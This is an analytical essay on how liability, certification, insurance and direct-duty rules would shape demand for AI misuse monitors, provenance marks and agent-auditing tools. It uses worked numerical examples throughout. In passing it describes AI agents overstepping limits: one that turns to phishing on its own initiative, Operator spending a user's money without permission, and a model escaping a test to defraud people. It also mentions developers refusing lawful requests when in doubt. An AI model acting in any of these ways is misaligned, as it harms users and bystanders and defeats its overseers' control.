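### When a vendor would develop tool B

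Suppose a vendor could develop tool B for $20m and then supply it to each client for $2m. As before, each client's service causes $10m of harm. Tool A sells for $1m and prevents 40% of the harm, while B would prevent 70%.

A client that always pays for harm would pay up to $4m for B, as calculated earlier. The vendor would then earn $2m per client and recover its development costs with 10 clients. The same calculation gives very different results under other liability rules.

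| Rule | Most a client would pay for B | Vendor's margin per client | Clients needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, client always pays | $4m | $2m | 10 |
| Strict liability, client pays half the time | $2.5m | $0.5m | 40 |
| Strict liability, client pays 40% of the time | $2.2m | $0.2m | 100 |
| Negligence, A is the required care | $1m | Loss of $1m | No number is enough |
| Negligence, B is the required care | $7m | $5m | 4 |

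If A's price reflects the cost of supplying it, developing B also becomes worthwhile for society at ten clients. For each client, B costs $1m more than A and prevents another $3m of harm. A vendor whose clients pay only part of the time will therefore abandon some tools worth developing.

The example assumes that the vendor can charge the highest price each client would accept. If the seller of A cut its price to $0.5m, a client that pays half the time would spend only $2m on B, and the vendor would earn nothing. If half of all such projects fail, the vendor needs twice as many clients to justify the attempt. The example also leaves out rivals who copy the tool, changes in the law, false positives, and clients that build their own tools.

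It fits businesses that deploy AI better than the few companies that develop the most capable models, because those developers mostly build their own classifiers. But each of those developers may have far more than $10m of harm at stake, so it can justify a large development budget without selling the classifiers it builds.

### Strict liability for developers

*The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) argues for strict liability. Liability doesn't require agreement about how dangerous AI is, because what the developer pays depends on the harm that actually occurs. Regulators who write detailed rules do need some agreement, and experts disagree widely. Weil also thinks the negligence standard is too lenient. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects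 courts to ask AI companies only whether they followed well-established safety practices, which in the example means buying A.

Under strict liability, developers would be the main buyers of monitoring tools, and they would want tools that prevent harm. The wording of the law would determine which ones they buy. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that covers cases in which an AI system does something that would be a legal wrong if a person did it. He gives the example of an agent that is asked to start a profitable internet business and decides to steal identities through phishing emails. The developer would pay if neither the user nor any company that modified the system had intended or could reasonably have foreseen such conduct. The bill would create demand for tools that stop agents from breaking the law on their own initiative. It would create little demand for tools that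 catch criminal customers, because the developer doesn't pay under this rule when the user intended the harm. But developers would have good reason to record users' instructions, since the records could show that the user was to blame.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Dean W. Ball, 2025) argues against making developers liable for their customers' misuse, whether under strict liability or negligence. Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone, pointing out that people defrauded over the phone can't sue the phone company. He thinks a company that sells something as general as intelligence could foresee almost any harm. He also expects lawyers to sue whichever company has the most money, so if a start-up built a careless agent on Anthropic's model, Anthropic would be the easiest target. In his view, judges and juries without technical expertise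 would set the first standards, and one bad ruling could delay American developers by more than a month when every month matters in the competition with China.

His historical evidence deserves some weight. In the 1980s, after courts had expanded liability, makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care providers and some towns struggled to afford insurance or to get it at all. In American injury cases, victims receive only about half of what defendants pay, and the rest goes to lawyers' fees and other costs.

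Weil replies that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still want to develop it after paying for the harm it causes. This is right for a company that collects most of the benefits of its product. But suppose a service earns its developer $5m and is worth another $4m to people who pay nothing for it. If the developer's lowest possible cost under strict liability is $6m, it closes the service, and society loses $3m. The fear that liability will deter innovation is therefore most convincing for research tools and free services, and least convincing for products priced close to what they are worth to customers.

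Strict liability can also fail because victims can't trace the harm, because the developer has too few assets to pay, or because the developer blocks lawful requests whenever it is in doubt.

American politicians are increasingly interested in this approach. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a bill by Congresswoman Lori Trahan that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* covers a state proposal to hold chatbot providers strictly liable. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, senators from both parties want civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, partly to give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents.

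### Who invests when a provider has many clients

Many companies use a model that someone else developed, so a liability rule affects a chain of firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, October 2026) models one provider that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with chatbots. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model, then bargains with each client over fees. The clients decide how much further training to pay for before they compete for customers. In the basic version, only the clients bear the cost of accidents, but the provider still has a reason to invest because it can charge more for a safer model.

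In a simplified case, a provider can add general training examples for $1 each, which benefit all ten of its clients. Each client can also collect its own examples, which suit its business better, for $10 each. To a client, *n* of the provider's examples are worth √*n* of its own. Each client wants the equivalent of 100 of its own examples, because one more would save it less than $10 in accidents. The provider can capture half of what its work saves the clients.

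If the provider adds *n* examples, each client saves $10 × √*n*. The provider's half of the savings across ten clients is $50 × √*n*, and its cost is $*n*. Its profit is highest at 625 examples, which are worth 25 to each client, and each client adds 75 of its own. If the provider could capture the whole saving, it would add 2,500. The clients would pay for the extra examples as a group, but each bargains separately, so the provider doesn't receive their full value.

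| Policy | Provider's examples | Each client's own examples | Total protection per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 625 | 75 | 100 |
| Fines make preventable accidents four times as costly to clients | 625 | 175 | 200 |
| Subsidy halves clients' training costs | 156 | 129 | 141 |
| Subsidy halves the provider's training costs | 2,500 | 50 | 100 |

Fines on clients make the service safer, but they don't change the provider's investment as long as clients do some training themselves. A subsidy to clients reduces the provider's investment, because the provider's work then saves them less money. A subsidy to the provider leads it to do much more training, but clients cut back by the same amount, so protection doesn't improve. When the provider's training is so good that clients add none, however, fines on clients and subsidies to the provider both lead the provider to invest more, and total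 protection rises.

Competition among the clients has mixed effects. A safer business takes customers from its rivals, so clients generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. More clients also make the provider's work more valuable, since each one benefits from it. But fierce competition reduces clients' profits, which makes further safety improvements worth less to them.

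According to Tsoy, dividing existing liability differently between the provider and its clients changes only the fees, because the provider passes its share on. New liability for the provider increases investment if safety training can prevent most of the harm. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, and investment falls. Weil's confidence and Ball's fears could therefore both be justified, for different kinds of harm.

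The result about dividing liability depends on each side knowing what the other does. It wouldn't hold for the architect in De Chiara and colleagues' analysis who relies on AI advice, because the developer can't make the architect check that advice. Tsoy's model also assumes that clients are similar and enforcement is perfect, and it covers ordinary errors rather than catastrophes. The model concerns safety training in general, but the same reasoning applies to a detection tool that a provider could build once for all its clients.

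### Negligence with a rising standard of care

No court can require B before someone has developed it, so negligence encourages the development of B less than the table of vendor margins suggests. Negligence looks best in the table because a client would pay up to $7m for a tool that removes all its liability.

The vendor therefore has to persuade the first clients to buy a tool they don't need. Suppose courts will require B once five firms use it. Those firms will pay only $1m each, so the vendor loses $5m on them. It can then earn $5m on each later client, and needs five to recover its total outlay of $25m. If it sees only a one-in-five chance that courts will raise the standard, it needs 25 later clients to break even on average. Negligence can thus support new tools, but the vendor's return depends on how judges behave.

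*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, suggests a way to reduce that uncertainty. Courts would presume a developer liable if its AI agent caused an injury by departing from published, peer-reviewed reliability methods or industry best practices. The developer could rebut this by proving that it had complied. A vendor that published good test results would then have some hope of its method becoming the benchmark. But large developers would have a reason to keep the best practices undemanding.

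Haykel points out another weakness in American negligence law, which is that victims who are partly at fault can be denied compensation. In 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, after he had logged it into his grocery account. A court might decide that he was partly to blame. Four states and the District of Columbia deny compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault, and 33 states deny it once the victim's share of the fault reaches 50% or 51%. Developers can often argue that the user gave poor instructions, which lowers the chance that they have to pay. They can't use this argument against bystanders, who gave no instructions.

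In the Hyperdimensional newsletter post *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball considers a compromise that would shield firms from liability if they follow the industry's best practices. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and insure itself against the remaining risk. That flexibility matters for new tools, though most buyers would probably choose the protected option. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft by Senate negotiators would give AI firms a duty of care and override state AI laws. A single national standard would give vendors a larger market, but if Congress set it too low, states could not raise it.

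### Immunity in return for certification

Ball's own proposal would give developers some legal immunity if they accepted private oversight. A government commission would license several private bodies, which would set technical standards and audit developers once a year. Developers could choose whether to join, and which body to use. A certified developer would be immune from injury and property claims over its customers' misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would still be liable if its own model escaped during a test and defrauded people. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards such a system might encourage.

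The certificate could be worth a lot to the vendor of tool B if a certifier required the tool. A developer that pays for half the harm has total costs of $4m with A and no certificate, so it would pay up to $4m for B, less the certifier's fee, to get one. The vendor would need about 10 clients instead of 40. Even a developer that pays for only a quarter of the harm would pay up to $2.5m, whereas without certification it would pay less than B costs to supply. A developer that pays for 10% of the harm would pay no more than $1m, because it has little liability to escape. The proposal needs a credible threat of lawsuits to work, and that threat is now weak for most misuse.

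If the certifier accepts tool A, nobody has a reason to buy tool B, and the victims of the remaining harm receive nothing. Haykel fears that certifiers will compete for clients by being lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would remove the immunity of every developer it had certified, so careful developers would avoid a lax certifier. But the commission might hesitate to punish several innocent companies for one company's failure, and Ball himself calls the power a blunt instrument.

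Haykel also doubts that a public official would know when a certifier's methods had become obsolete, which could happen within weeks. The most dangerous developers might never apply for certification. A developer could also install an impressive monitoring system for the annual audit and neglect it for the rest of the year, as TD Bank neglected its monitoring scenarios.

Milder forms of immunity would leave victims with more legal recourse. Ball suggests that immunity could end above a threshold, such as $500m of property damage, or that certification could merely create a presumption of reasonable care. Haykel discusses capping damages, or limiting immunity to claims by the developer's own customers. Limiting immunity to customers' claims seems best suited to misuse, since most victims of AI scams have no contract with the developer and so could still sue.

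Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote the paper, and Fathom sponsored a similar Californian bill, SB 813. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the original version gave certified developers a defence in injury and property suits unless they had caused the harm intentionally. An analysis for the California Legislature lists the state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers among the opponents of an earlier draft. The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to change the type of legal protection the bill offered.

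California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The California State Senate calls it a voluntary system of independent verification, starting in January 2027. A certificate that gives little protection in court would have to attract developers in other ways, such as reassuring corporate customers or lowering insurance premiums. According to separate Fathom announcements, Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea (Fathom, 2026) and Connecticut's legislature has passed a pilot programme.

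### Compulsory insurance

Compulsory insurance is mainly useful for judgment-proof companies, which otherwise have little reason to buy any tool. A law could require such a company to insure against the full harm it might cause before offering its service. The insurer would charge for the risk, so the company would pay less if it reduced that risk.

If premiums exactly matched expected losses, a company liable for all harm would pay a premium of $6m with tool A and $3m with tool B. It would then pay up to $4m for B, as a wealthy firm would under strict liability. But a 25% discount, as in cyber insurance, would cut the $6m premium by only $1.5m, so the company would pay at most $2.5m for B, and the vendor would need 40 clients instead of 10. Compulsory insurance would therefore encourage investment in detection tools much more if insurers measured how well each tool worked.

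Insurers could require tools as a condition of cover. Small deployers would probably buy standard packages of filters and logs that an insurer had already tested. That would suit independent vendors, since approval by a few insurers could bring them hundreds of clients.

The main danger is that nobody will sell the insurance. Many insurers are now excluding AI from their general policies, and a legal requirement to buy cover could force small companies that can't get it to close. Large developers could insure themselves, so the rule might strengthen their position against smaller competitors. A legislature could reduce this risk by starting with narrow uses, such as agents that make payments, and by capping the required cover, though the cap would leave catastrophic harm largely uninsured.

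Haykel identifies related problems in funds that would compensate victims regardless of who was at fault. There is too little data to set contributions accurately. If membership is voluntary, the safest developers may leave to avoid subsidising the others. Members may also take less care because the fund pays for their mistakes. Compulsory membership would keep the safest developers in the fund, but members might still take less care. A fund that charged everyone the same would create no demand for monitoring tools, however quickly it paid victims. The American oil-spill fund avoids some of these problems by paying victims first and then recovering the money from those responsible.

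### Shared residual liability

Even the richest AI companies couldn't pay for the worst accidents. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if one company causes a catastrophe and can't cover all the damage, the other frontier companies should pay the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which guaranty associations pay policyholders when a member insurer fails.

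Suppose five companies have $100bn each, and one of them has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $500bn of harm. A monitoring tool that halved this chance would prevent $250m of expected harm a year. The company itself would save only $50m a year, since it can't lose more than the $100bn it has. If the other four had to pay the remaining $400bn, the tool would save them a total of $200m a year. The five companies together would then gain from the tool if it cost less than $250m a year.

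Friedman expects companies to respond by checking on one another, agreeing on outside audits and sharing safety tools. A company that invents a way to detect dangerous behaviour in its models now has little reason to share it with a competitor. Under his proposal it would have a reason to share, because an accident at the competitor could cost it billions. The companies might also set up a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done, and offer more cover to members with better safeguards.

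This design would pay for tools against rare and extreme harms, such as detectors for biological weapons research or monitors for powerful AI agents that companies use internally. It would not pay for tools against ordinary fraud, since the company responsible can afford the damages. Friedman points out that the design also depends on other liability rules, because the shared liability applies only after a court has found one company liable.

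One objection is that companies will take less care if their competitors share the bill. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own assets first, so that its competitors pay only for losses that victims would otherwise have borne.

The formula for dividing the bill is a more serious weakness for detection tools. Friedman suggests using measures such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. These mostly measure company size, so buying a better monitor wouldn't reduce a company's share. Each company would also prefer its competitors to pay for shared tools. Effective monitoring would require rivals to reveal sensitive information to one another, and might need an exemption from competition law. The industry can also pay only so much. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, far more than the five companies in the example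 could cover.

### A direct duty to install a tool

A legislature could require AI companies to install a detection tool. This creates the most certain demand, since every company covered by the rule has to buy or build one. If the law accepts any filter, companies will choose the cheapest, and B will stay undeveloped. If the law names a particular product, its seller can charge a very high price and has little reason to improve it.

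A duty to achieve a result works better. A rule that required companies to stop 70% of harmful uses would create a market for B, and for any cheaper tool that worked as well. The regulator could announce the rule several years in advance, as the card networks did with chip cards, so that vendors had time to develop a product. The regulator would also need its own tests, including a limit on false positives, because otherwise a company could meet the target by blocking anything slightly suspicious.

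In Tsoy's model, minimum safety rules never reduce total protection, but weak ones may not increase it. In the example with ten clients, a rule that made the provider add 2,500 training examples would only lead clients to cut their own from 75 to 50. A rule that made each client reach a total of 150 would increase protection, because clients would have to make up the difference. Very strict rules could lead clients to stop using AI or drive the provider out of the market.

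Privacy is a greater problem here than under the other designs, because a company can't decline a search it considers too intrusive to be worthwhile. A duty to scan for misuse would make providers inspect millions of innocent conversations, and in the United States it could conflict with constitutional limits on compelled searches. A duty to mark images raises far fewer concerns, provided the mark doesn't identify the user.

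Openly released models are the hardest case. Ball considers monitoring them through the chips they run on, but rejects the idea because it would put a security weakness into every advanced AI chip and might let the government watch all AI computing. As a warning, he cites reports that Chinese hackers entered American phone networks partly through access that the law had required for police wiretaps.

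### Matching designs to tools

The same liability design can have opposite effects on different tools. Strict liability, for example, would make a developer pay for every harmful fake its model produced. This would discourage developers from putting invisible watermarks on images, because a watermark would help victims prove where a fake came from.

| Design | Misuse monitoring | Provenance | Agent auditing |
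|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strong demand for filters, but only where victims can trace the harm | Discourages marks that identify the developer | Strong demand for tools that block unauthorised actions; logs need a presumption against firms without them |
| Negligence with a rising standard | Established filters first, better ones if courts notice them | Marks, once they are normal practice | Logs that show the firm took care |
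| Immunity for certified firms | Whatever the certifier requires | Marks and detectors, if the immunity covers harm from fakes | Logs and tests designed for the certifier |
| Compulsory insurance | Filters that insurers can test | Little demand | Logs as a condition of cover, and tools that reduce claims |
| Shared residual liability | Shared detectors for catastrophic misuse | Almost none | Checks by competitors on the most powerful agents |
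| Direct duty | Strong demand if the regulator measures results | Strong demand for marks, and for good detectors if the law sets a minimum accuracy | Basic logs |

Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance would probably do the most to increase development of agent-auditing tools. A customer usually knows which company's agent spent her money, so the company would have to pay in most cases, as British banks do for scams. Many businesses will deploy agents, so an independent vendor has a realistic chance of finding 10 or even 40 clients. This assumes that courts presume against companies without adequate records, that insurers reward tools that work, and that deployers can get cover at a tolerable price. The law would also have to cover purely financial losses.

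Strict liability would do much less for misuse monitoring at present, because victims of AI scams can rarely trace the harm to a particular model. As Ramakrishnan warns, liability could also discourage developers from investigating. A duty to detect a measured share of test cases would do more, because it doesn't depend on victims' evidence. Most of the resulting investment would probably happen inside large providers, while smaller ones bought from vendors. The regulator would have to keep its test cases secret and change them often, or companies would buy tools that detected the test cases but missed real misuse.

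Provenance marking also needs a direct legal duty, because the people who benefit from a mark don't pay for it. Europe and California already have such a duty, so the main remaining weakness is the accuracy of the detectors.

If a legislature had to choose one design for all three, a duty to achieve measured results would be safest, because it works even when nobody can trace the harm. It would probably lead to less invention in agent auditing than strict liability, since a company gains nothing by exceeding the target. A small company might also struggle to meet a target set for a large one. Regulators could apply the duty only above a certain number of users, but criminals might then move to the smaller services.
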